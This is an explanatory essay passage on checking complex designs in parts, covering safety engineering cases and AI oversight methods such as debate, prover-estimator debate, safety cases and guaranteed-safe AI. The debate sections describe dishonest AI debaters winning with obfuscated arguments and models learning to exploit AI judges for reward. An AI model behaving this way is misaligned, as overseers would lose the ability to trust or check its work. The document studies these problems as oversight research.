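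| Distributor | receives 2, answers 4 | receives 2, answers 4 | If both processors receive the same input, it is the correct one |

In every row, the checker sees two matching answers and passes on the 4 as safe.

Rushby considers the cases with two faults improbable. This is reasonable for random hardware faults, which engineers use such pairs to catch, but not for an error in the program, because identical processors would both be affected, as Ariane 5's two guidance units were.

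The case of 2 and −2 needs only one fault, and an analyst could easily miss it. If the analyst simplified the model by having the processors add 1 to their input instead of squaring it, different inputs would always give different answers and the problem would never appear. Rushby avoids this by leaving the calculation unspecified, so the model checker can try any calculation that would cause trouble. In Rushby's repair, the design's checker also receives the inputs. It detects that 2 and −2 differ and raises the alarm, so the design no longer needs the assumption.

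The repair does not help if the distributor sends 2 to both processors, because their inputs agree. Whoever uses the pair must ensure in some other way that a shared input is correct. The model also shows only the paths that the engineer included. If both processors share a power supply, for example, one electrical fault might disturb both. A model that omits the supply would not show that this supposedly improbable double fault has a single cause.

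### Working backwards from accidents

Another way to find missing requirements is to start with the accidents that a system must avoid. Leveson's procedure for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Thomas (2020) divides it into four steps in *STPA Introduction*. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* applies STPA to the software that controls a train's doors. A simplified version of that example follows.

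The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is an injury to a passenger. The hazards include doors that open while the train is moving or away from a platform, doors that close on someone, and doors that stay shut when passengers need to escape.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what information the controllers get back. The door controller sends commands to a motor and receives sensor data on whether the door is open, whether somebody is in the doorway, whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform and whether there is an emergency. The controller acts on its record of these conditions, and that record may be wrong.

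In the third step, the analyst takes each command and asks when giving it, or failing to give it, would be hazardous. For the command to open the doors, some of the answers are:

| Train | At a platform? | Emergency? | If the doors open | If they stay shut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | No | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | No | No | Hazardous | Safe |
| Stopped | Yes | No | Safe | Safe |
| Stopped | Yes | Yes | Safe | Hazardous |
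| Moving | No | Yes | Hazardous | Hazardous |

If there is an emergency on a moving train, opening the doors and keeping them closed are both hazardous. The rules "never open the doors while moving" and "always open them in an emergency" are each sensible, but they conflict, as call waiting and call forwarding do. The analyst has found the conflict on paper, and the designers can resolve it by requiring the train to stop before the doors open.

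Finally, the analyst asks how each hazardous command could arise. Suppose the speed sensor's specification allows it to report zero below 3 kilometres per hour, because the driver's display doesn't need such low speeds. The door controller treats zero as "stopped" and opens the doors while the train is rolling. Both components meet their specifications, so a search for broken components would miss the hazard. The remedy is a new requirement, such as one for a separate signal that confirms the wheels have stopped.

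STPA is best at finding unexpected behaviour on known paths, because the analyst follows the arrows in the diagram. Asking what might mislead a controller can also reveal a path that nobody had drawn. Thomas's 2024 edition of *STPA Introduction* traces the suspected failure of Mars Polar Lander to its computer wrongly registering that it had landed, and traces that error to vibration from the unfolding legs. The example illustrates the method well, but the analysis is much easier when the cause is already known than it is before launch.

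An analysis can also miss things outside the boundary the analyst draws. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a car-rental company in Washington state that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled all the rental cars aboard, and the ferry system came to a standstill until tow trucks could remove them. The device and the ferries both worked, and an analyst studying the device would have found the problem only by considering that the cars might travel by ferry.

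Two older methods are widely used. Fault tree analysis works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each component can fail and works forwards to the consequences. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply these methods and STPA to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but it took them longer.

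Leveson and Thomas say instead that STPA takes much less time than the older methods, and that in every comparison it found all the accident scenarios the older methods did and many more. Leveson invented STPA, so independent evidence deserves more weight. But the method may be slow mainly for beginners. The experiment also counted requirements rather than accidents prevented, and a longer list of requirements does not necessarily make a design safer.

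### Certifying one component at a time

Regulators examine whole aircraft, rather than approving a component once for any manufacturer to use, because engineers cannot foresee every interaction. Rushby (2001), in *Modular Certification*, illustrates this with Concorde's tyres. In normal use, a tyre affects the aircraft through the load it carries and the heat it gives off after the wheels retract, and a tyre maker can test for both. But a disintegrating tyre can also puncture the fuel tanks in the wings. The same tyre might not pose this danger on another aircraft, and the only way to find out is to examine it on that aircraft.

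Designers usually describe interfaces between working components, but a regulator must also consider what a component might do when it fails. Rushby concludes that certifying components separately is infeasible in general. He thinks it may be possible for programs that share a partitioned computer, because a failed program there can harm the others only by sending them bad data or doing its own job badly.

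The programs' contracts would have to cover failures as well as normal operation. For example, the software for a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing, may use data from the engine controller. Its contract must specify how a failed engine controller is assumed to behave, and what the software will do if the data are wrong or stop arriving. Engineers would then have to show that the reverser works safely under every combination of faults it is supposed to tolerate, and that it always meets either its normal guarantees or a stated set of reduced ones.

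They would also have to prevent a domino effect, in which the engine controller's reduced service degrades the reverser, whose response degrades the engine controller further. Rushby solves this by ranking faults and guarantees by level, with level 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for more serious problems. If a program has a level-1 fault and all its neighbours provide guarantees of level 1 or better, it must do the same. One level-1 fault therefore cannot push the programs down to level 2.

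Rushby adds that a program should never let another program control its progress. If a sender waits for each message to be acknowledged and the receiver fails, the sender may wait forever, and then both programs have failed. A sender that carries on avoids this, though waiting might seem more reliable.

His scheme addresses both classes of interaction, using partitioning for unanticipated paths and contracts for behaviour on known ones. Its weakness is that the contracts may omit an assumption. In *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, Graydon and Bate argue that neither careful people nor formal analysis can guarantee a complete list of assumptions. Their example is a program that estimates a lorry's remaining fuel. It seems harmless by itself, but a wrong estimate can let the driver run out of fuel, and some large vehicles are uncontrollable without engine power. They would let developers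 reuse evidence about a component but still require a safety analysis of each system that contains it.

### Testing the assembled system

Engineers may still miss interactions when they analyze a design, so they also test the components together, usually in stages. If two components that each passed their own tests fail when joined, engineers have one connection to investigate. If they join 50 at once, the fault could lie in any of 1,225 pairs.

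Engineers can first simulate the missing components, then replace the simulations with real components as these become available. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its autonomy software on a real computer with seL4, while a second system simulated the aircraft's performance and its payload. The last stage should be an uninterrupted test of the complete mission, which Boeing did not run for Starliner. These tests can reveal an interaction of either class, but only in situations that the testers create.

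A run-time monitor keeps checking the system after it enters service. In some aircraft, a very simple component checks for violations of a safety property and shuts down the monitored component if one occurs. The monitor doesn't need to identify the cause, so it can respond to interactions of either class. For the water heater, a separate thermometer and a switch would be enough.

But a monitor can enforce only a property that somebody has written down, and if it works by shutting a component down, the shutdown has to be safe. Cutting power to a heater is harmless, but Ariane 5 was lost after its shutdown rule disabled both guidance units. Rushby says monitors and similar techniques make failures rarer or less severe but do not eliminate them.

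Engineers can also limit the first use of a system so that a failure does little damage. During Little Bird's flight tests, a safety pilot on board could switch off the automatic controls. This helps with any kind of interaction if somebody notices the problem in time to act.

### The James Webb Space Telescope

NASA could not test the complete James Webb Space Telescope in its working environment, about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, and nobody could go and repair it after launch. Its mirror and a five-layer sunshield the size of a tennis court had to fold up for launch and open in space. NASA counted 344 single points of failure, most of them connected with the unfolding.

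Engineers tested the James Webb Space Telescope in large sections. In 2017, they tested the mirrors and scientific instruments together for about 100 days in a vacuum chamber in Houston, at temperatures close to those in space. They tested the spacecraft and sunshield together as a separate section. When they exposed that section to simulated launch noise in 2018, screws and washers came loose from the sunshield's covers.

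Engineers joined the two sections of the telescope in 2019. They then put the complete telescope, folded for launch, through vibration and noise tests. They also unfolded the sunshield and the mirror on the assembled telescope, but in a clean room at ordinary temperature and pressure, with equipment to offset gravity. They never operated the whole telescope in a cold vacuum with the sunshield open. They relied on computer models and the results of the partial tests to predict how its hot and cold sides would behave together.

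The telescope launched on 25 December 2021, finished unfolding two weeks later, and produced its first full-colour images in July 2022. This is strong evidence that a complex system can work the first time even if engineers haven't tested all of it under real conditions. But it is only one success, and the project cost about 10 billion dollars and launched more than a decade later than NASA had first planned. The engineers also had decades of experience with how materials behave in a cold vacuum, which helped them build accurate models.

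The unfolding was a limited first use, because controllers on Earth sent the commands for the main steps and could stop between them. When switches failed to confirm that the sunshield's covers had rolled back, the controllers paused and confirmed it from temperature and motion readings. They later postponed tightening the sunshield while they adjusted the power supply and let some motors cool. Mars Polar Lander's controllers could not intervene like this during its descent.

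## Can checking the steps of an argument expose a flaw in the whole?

NASA's engineers inferred that the James Webb telescope would work in space from many separate claims, including that the sunshield opened correctly in the clean room and that the computer models matched the tests of each section. Engineers who check any design in parts make the same kind of argument. Each step is a claim that a component meets its contract, that an assumption holds, or that a list of connections is complete, and the conclusion is that the assembled design is safe.

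A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but many steps in a safety argument need human judgement, and people may have time for only some of them. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, and each is 99.9% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that all of them are right is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

Real mistakes tend to cluster, so the true figure could be higher. If exactly one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has only a 2% chance of finding it, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. Spot checks work much better when an argument fails only if many steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who checks 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one.

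AI safety researchers have studied this problem because they want people to supervise AI systems whose work is too long or complicated to check in full.

### Judges who see one step each

In factored cognition, helpers each work on a small part of a hard question without seeing the rest, and someone combines their answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the research organisation Ought developed the idea. If it worked, a group could judge a book-length argument that none of its members had read in full.

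Ought (2020) tried checking arguments step by step, using claims about Roger Ebert's film reviews. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then made the best case for the claim, using subclaims backed by short quotes, and a second expert added quotes that undermined the case. Each judge saw one step, such as a subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. Ought accepted the main claim only if the judges accepted every step.

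Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. When judges assessed the steps, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, but it chose the rule for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results. Under another reasonable rule, only about 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims. The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps.

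Under that rule, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges did not notice that important evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics and the reviewer's excitement that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and no subclaim connected the excitement to the politics. The second expert could not point this out because the rules allowed only quotes, and a quote cannot show that something is missing.

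In another case, the claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the quotes from a review called them "kids" and "brats". A judge who saw only those quotes could reasonably accept the claim. Other parts of the review indicated that the activists were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The judge erred because this information was outside the step, much as someone testing only call waiting would not learn about call forwarding.

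The arguments in this experiment averaged about four steps, and Ought could not tell whether longer arguments worked better than shorter ones. In a comment on *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (Evans, 2020), Wei Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find nothing more recent.

### Two AI systems and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. When one system supports a claim with several smaller claims, the other picks the smaller claim it thinks is wrong. They then argue about that claim in the same way, until they reach one the judge can settle directly.

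*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one system has written a large change to a program. A critic objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the function step by step, and the critic disputes a step that uses a software library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the critic answers that the program uses a different version of the library. The judge only has to look up the version and doesn't need to read the program.

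If each claim rests on two others, ten rounds of debate narrow an argument with 1,024 steps to a single step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that debate can in theory settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that both systems have unlimited computing power, so the critic can always find which half of the argument contains the flaw. When they published the proposal, they had tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

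### Errors that neither side can find

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often win by making an argument whose error neither side can locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

A simple example is a debate about whether a number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both systems can run a quick test that shows the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. The dishonest system says the number is prime. It divides the range where the smaller factor could lie into two parts and claims that neither part contains a factor. One of these claims must be false, but the honest system doesn't know which and has to guess. The dishonest system then divides the chosen part in the same way. After ten rounds, the honest system has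 about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having guessed right every time. If it guessed wrong even once, the judge examines a true claim and the dishonest system wins.

The honest system could tell the judge that there must be an error somewhere. But a dishonest critic could say the same about a long, correct argument, and in both cases almost every step the judge examines would be right. Barnes and Christiano did not think the prime-number argument would fool a judge in practice, because the honest system could explain that factors are hard to find and that failing to find one proves little.

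They also gave a general recipe for defending a false claim F. The debater chooses a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". If A is false, the first claim is false, and if A is true, the second is. With slightly more elaborate statements, the debater can keep splitting the claims into 4, 8 or even 1,024, exactly one of which is false.

Barnes and Christiano encountered the problem in debates between people on physics questions involving icebergs, trains and a ball on a string. They chose judges who could reason carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and they found no feature that distinguished these arguments from long honest ones. They had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts, who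 might have found the errors. The experiments therefore show that people can produce such arguments, but not how often the arguments would succeed.

A safety argument for a large design could cause the same difficulty even if everyone involved is honest. An experienced engineer may be sure that at least one of a design's 1,000 new connections is faulty, yet be unable to identify one. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for flaws or can still hold despite a few.

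### A critic who only estimates

One remedy is to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), in which the honest system no longer needs an enormous amount of computation to win. But writing everything out gives up much of debate's appeal, which was that the two systems could go straight to the disputed part.

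In prover-estimator debate, the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability for the main claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few subclaims.
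3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. A program randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to these probabilities and works out what the marks imply for the main claim. The prover gains points if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
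5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last claim, and the prover gains or loses points by comparing the verdict with the estimator's last probability.

The points at stake grow with each round, so an honest prover who exposes a bad estimate late in the debate can recover any earlier losses.

Suppose the prover divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither system can tell which. The estimator answers that exactly one is false and that all ten are equally likely to be false, so it gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks a subclaim that is probably true, in which case the estimate is only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimate is about 1 point too low. The prover gains very little, even though nobody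 has found the flaw.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two bounds on a prover's average reward. An honest prover who can answer every subclaim earns at least a certain amount on average, whatever the estimator does, provided that the argument is stable (roughly, that small errors in the subclaims cannot overturn it). For every prover, some estimator limits the average reward to roughly that amount multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. A prover trained to maximize its average reward therefore has to answer nearly all questions correctly.

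The limit on dishonest provers holds even for unstable arguments, so an unstable argument does not help a bad design pass. However, the method may reject a good design because nobody has a stable argument for it.

However, the guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so it may not hold for the one design someone has to approve. The estimator may also need a great deal of computation, since the proved limit grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists but uses the true answers to construct it, so in practice developers would have to rely on training to find one. In a July 2026 revision, the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem that came from their original definition of stability.

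### Are engineering arguments stable?

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is at most ρ times as likely to be wrong as its least reliable subclaim, no matter how the errors coincide. A small ρ means that a few mistakes do little harm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug. If 66 of 99 studies support it, 17 of those would have to be flawed to remove the majority, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support it, one flawed study is enough to remove the majority, so ρ is 50. An argument that needs all of its 1,000 steps to be right has a ρ of 1,000.

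*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses this number in a simpler method. The critic first calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and the prover loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks a subclaim at random, favouring those that matter most, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If the claim about the 66 studies is false, at least 17 of them must be flawed, so the critic picks a flawed one about a quarter of the time.

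Over three rounds of such claims, one debate catches a false answer at least 1 time in 64, and 300 debates catch it about 99% of the time. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ claims, or nearly a million. The guarantee holds for each individual question, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better if it can only ask people for their judgements. An argument in which every step must be right therefore needs roughly as many judgements as it has steps.

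Some engineering arguments are stable. Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 parts of about equal weight, the weight limit is 10% above the estimated total, and no estimate is more than 50% too low. More than 200 estimates would have to be wrong for the aircraft to exceed the limit, so ρ is about 5. Arguments about a total are often stable when the margin is generous.

A single harmful interaction is enough to make the claim that a design has none false. Ariane 5 was lost because of one unprotected variable, and Mars Polar Lander probably because of one sentence missing from a specification. Extra safeguards help less than one might expect. If a design has 1,000 hazards and three safeguards against each, an accident requires all three safeguards against a hazard to fail, but this could happen with any of the 1,000 hazards, so ρ is still 1,000.

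Brown-Cohen and colleagues are more hopeful about software. They suggest that a prover could supply so many tests that the case for the program does not depend on any one of them. But tests can all miss the same flaw, as those of Ariane 5's guidance unit did. A case built on those tests would have depended on one claim, that they covered the conditions of the flight.

Both methods also assume that correct answers to the subclaims settle the main claim. In an interaction failure, that assumption is false. If the prover offers only "component 1 passed", "component 2 passed" and so on, no debate about those subclaims can expose the problem, because they are all true. Someone has to reject the division into these subclaims or insist on further ones about the interfaces.

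Most arguments that a complex design is free of interaction failures are therefore unlikely to be stable, though some of their parts plausibly are. But the prover needs only one stable argument, and engineers can sometimes change the design to make one possible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest that future methods might use computer-checked proofs where claims require precision, and debate for the rest.

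### Debate in practice

Recent experiments have mostly tested simpler forms of debate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026) used AI judges on programming and logic tasks. It reports that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims. With some pairs of models, judges did much less checking of their own after a critic had responded, and debate had no effect. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so one good critique provided most of the benefit.

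*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) went further and trained a model through debates about difficult mathematics problems. Without debate, models can learn to earn high marks by exploiting the judge's weaknesses instead of solving the problems. Debate reduced this, but the researchers had to limit speeches to 150 words, and they think models would probably learn to exploit the judge without such restrictions. The limit sometimes left the critic too little room to explain an error, which could be a serious handicap if the error involved several components. Both experiments used AI judges, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that people benefit from debate in a way that weaker models do not.

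*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines how debate could support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. The sketch divides a claim about the AI system's safety into subclaims. Unless the subclaims logically imply the claim, the developer must add a "side-claim" explaining why they are sufficient, and must also respond to possible objections. Ought's judges often missed gaps at this kind of step, so it helps if the developer states the reasoning openly. But the paper concludes that the argument "is not strong with current techniques" and that developers need much better techniques before they can rely on it.

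*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises such safety cases for departing from the engineering practice they borrow from. AI researchers have tended to present them after development, to justify releasing the system. In industries such as aviation, engineers are supposed to develop the safety case alongside the system and use it to find hazards while they can still change the design.

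## Could a world-altering design be divided into parts that people can check?

A safety case for a pivotal act would have to cover both the design and the AI systems that produced it, and dividing the work is meant to address both. In the strongest form of the proposal, people first write down what the finished system must do and what it must never do. They then divide it into components and write a contract for each. Each design task goes to a limited AI system. One task might be to find a material that absorbs a certain gas below a certain temperature. The AI system can't reach the internet, keeps no memory of other tasks, and isn't told what the material is for. People test each result or have a tool check it, and they reject whatever they can't check. They also prove that the contracts together imply the properties required of the whole system, and they join the components in stages,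 testing as they go.

If the design were divided this way, no single AI system would need the broad understanding of the world that might make it dangerous. People would not have to work out an AI system's goals, because a bench test of a material's capacity gives the same result whatever the designer's motives. People already build large things this way. No one engineer understands every part of an airliner, and airliners are very safe.

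### The case that no weak pivotal act exists

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, published the best-known case against such plans in 2022. He was writing about any AI output that people would check before using, but three of his points apply to divided designs. He says that no AI system too weak to be dangerous could perform a pivotal act. He says that an AI system's outputs take effect in a world people only partly understand, so people can't tell from inspecting an output whether its consequences will be good. And he says that no output people can check is powerful enough to be pivotal.

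He argues that if people could perform a pivotal act with what they know now, they would not need AI to do it, so a pivotal design must contain something that people could not have worked out for themselves. To conclude that people could not check the design either, he also needs the premise that people can't verify what they couldn't have invented, which he mostly asserts.

He comes closest to supporting it with a comparison. Someone from the thirteenth century who saw the plans for an air conditioner would not understand why cold air comes out, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew then. But a thirteenth-century smith who managed to build one could feel the cold air. The comparison is good evidence that reading a design is not enough, but much weaker evidence that testing it would not help.

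The claim that no weak pivotal act exists is also mostly an assertion. Yudkowsky's evidence is that nobody he knows of has named one and that he sees no reason why one should exist. A failed search is some evidence, but almost any such act would alarm the public, so someone who had thought of one might keep quiet.

He also asks for more than engineers usually need when he talks about understanding all the effects of an AI system's actions. The engineers who checked the water heater described earlier could not say how hot the water would be at any given moment. They proved only that it would never exceed 100 °C, which was what they needed to know.

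Yudkowsky thinks people could solve the problem with a hundred years and unlimited attempts, but doubts that they can do it in time on the first attempt that matters. He says he would accept a powerful AI system that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, the fact that a divided design might contain one undiscovered clash between its parts isn't enough to reject it, although most other people would want a much better chance.

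If people could check every component, every contract and the proof that the contracts imply safety, they would have checked the whole design. So if Yudkowsky is right, people must be unable to do at least one of these checks for any sufficiently powerful design, though his argument doesn't establish which. The accidents and software failures described earlier suggest that people would fail to check the list of assumptions and interfaces, since engineers got those wrong even in systems they understood well.

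### Is checking easier than designing?

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate, replied in the same year that Yudkowsky's claim about checking was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He thinks checking is much easier than producing in almost every field of research and development. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can test a theory they could never have invented, and someone with a new computer chip can find out how good it is by running programs on it.

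A second AI system can make checking easier still. The recorded talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* gives the example of software bugs. People are poor at finding them, but if a language model points to a line and names an input that causes a problem, a programmer can judge fairly easily whether the bug is real.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* traces a much wider disagreement about AI to this question. Its writer guesses that Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and says that if this were true, the two would mostly agree about AI. Critics of Christiano's position argue that much of an expert's skill lies in knowing which questions to ask, so a checker without that skill may ask the wrong ones. They add that checkers can miss subtle errors. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven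 years before one of them found the flaw.

Interaction failures are a hard case for Christiano's view because people often don't think to ask the question that would reveal them. Many of his examples also depend on trying out what is being evaluated. He thinks a chip's design and manufacturing process are also easier to evaluate than to create, but says he has less direct experience of that. People could try out the components of a pivotal design, which supports his view on local checks, but they could not try out the pivotal act itself.

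Yet no method can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but anyone can write a program that obviously does. Similarly, people could insist that AI systems produce designs that are easier to check, with few connections, wide margins and a proof attached. These requirements can make a design perform worse. In the *Vero* benchmark, AI agents sometimes chose a less efficient algorithm to make their proofs manageable. Much of the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Christiano is therefore about how powerful a design can be if its designers may use only methods that people can check.

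### Many limited services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI could consist of many services rather than a single agent with its own goals. Each service would do a limited task, such as designing a circuit, within set limits on time and computing power, then deliver the result and stop. A service could be extremely good at its task without having plans beyond it.

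In later work, Drexler describes how people might use such services for large projects. Some services would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. People would choose a plan, and separate systems would carry it out in small steps while others monitored the results.

This directly answers the claim that powerful work requires a powerful and dangerous agent. It offers less protection against interaction failures in what the services produce. The people who built Mars Polar Lander also had bounded tasks. One team tested the legs and another wrote the landing software, and the result went wrong without anyone having hidden goals. The critics and small steps that Drexler proposes could catch some of these failures, but only if a critic sees both components and the steps are small enough that work can stop in time.

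### Checking a design against a model of the world

A more formal approach aims to include the surroundings in the proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a numerical limit on the risk, that anyone can audit. The paper is mainly about the behaviour of AI systems, but people could use the same three parts to check something an AI system has designed.

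The proof for the water heater already has this form. Its specification is that the water never exceeds 100 °C, and its world model consists of the assumptions about how fast the water warms and how accurate the sensor is. The proof covers every possible sequence of readings, which no number of tests could do.

Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should also be cautious, allowing for everything that could happen and perhaps for some things that couldn't. An engineer who is unsure how fast the water warms could assume 2 degrees per second instead of 1. The proof would still work, because the heat stays on only if the water is below 97 °C, so the water would be below 99 °C a second later. At 5 degrees per second the proof would fail, so a cautious assumption can replace exact knowledge only while the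 design has enough margin.

A world model that met this requirement would deal with both kinds of interaction failure that Rushby describes, since it would include every path between components and everything that could travel along it. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that the proposal only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

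*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, people could not measure the starting conditions well enough to derive strong guarantees. In the comments, one reader replied that the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together give a complete formal account of everything in ordinary experience. The reader may be right about the laws, but nobody can calculate from them how long a new material will last in damp air. Engineers measure that instead, so their model contains a measurement, with its uncertainty, rather than a law of nature.

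*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists both world models with formal guarantees and systems built from smaller verified components as worthwhile research, but notes that reliable simplified versions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

AI systems might help by learning the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn to predict their surroundings while building a simplified model that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier research in which the simplified model's error could be measured. But Yu (2026), reviewing 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models*, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't ensure safety, because an error in the observations, the model's memory or its predicted dynamics can lead to an unsafe decision. The risk is especially high for a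 design that changes the world, since it may create conditions that never occurred in the data.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of the proposal. He hoped to show that AI could do valuable work in areas such as energy and supply chains under mathematical guarantees, and that this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", which would allow an action only after verifying it.

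The programme has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped a planned competition for teams to develop specialised AI because general AI models had improved so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and shifted its focus to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says that fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available.

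Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out the new plan in May 2026. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and that £18 million once intended for training AI has gone to tools that let many AI agents write and check formal proofs. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theoretical projects as closed and others as active, with funding still open for teams that build and verify security-critical components.

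ARIA attributed these changes to the pace of AI progress, so they are not evidence that formal world models fail. Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to power grids, medical devices and scientific models. But the programme will first test its methods on software, where partitioning and exact specifications are easiest to achieve. One early candidate was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power and water systems. Success there would be little evidence that the methods work for designs whose components interact through air, heat or living things.

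Ammann also agrees with much of what the critics say about where the difficulty lies. She writes that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to understand and audit. Her programme funds tools to help them, including monitors that compare incoming observations with the world model and raise an alarm if the two disagree. Such a monitor would partly answer the objection that nobody can show in advance that the model is right, as long as there is still time to act after the alarm.

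### An illustration: removing carbon dioxide from the air

Suppose limited AI systems design a worldwide network of machines that remove 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year. Most of the numbers in this example are invented. The network would change the world on a large scale, and the example includes the kinds of checks that such a design would need. The network would not be a pivotal act in MIRI's sense, because it would not stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

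Each machine blows air over a sorbent, a material that binds carbon dioxide. A heater then warms the sorbent so that it releases the gas for storage underground, and the cycle repeats. Engineers can check some requirements on a single part, some on a pair of parts, and others only on the whole network.

| Requirement | What it concerns | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The sorbent captures 50 grams per kilogram in each cycle | One part | Weigh a sample before and after |
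| The sorbent survives the heat that releases the gas | A pair | Run a sorbent and a heater together |
| The world can supply enough energy | The whole | Add up the demand on paper |
| The oceans respond as expected | The whole at full scale | Model it, then watch as the network grows |

The first check is easy and doesn't require understanding how the AI system found the sorbent. An experienced chemist and a student with a good set of scales should get the same answer.

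For the second, suppose the sorbent team shows that its material lasts 10,000 cycles at 90 °C. The heater team has to release all the gas within ten minutes, and finds that this requires 110 °C. Both teams meet their specifications, but at 110 °C the sorbent lasts only 2,000 cycles. Over its life, a kilogram then captures 100 kilograms of carbon dioxide instead of 500, so the network uses up 100 million tonnes of sorbent a year instead of 20 million. If the contract stated the 90 °C limit, the teams would find the conflict without running a test. If the contract omitted it, they would find the conflict within three months by testing the two parts together at one cycle an hour.

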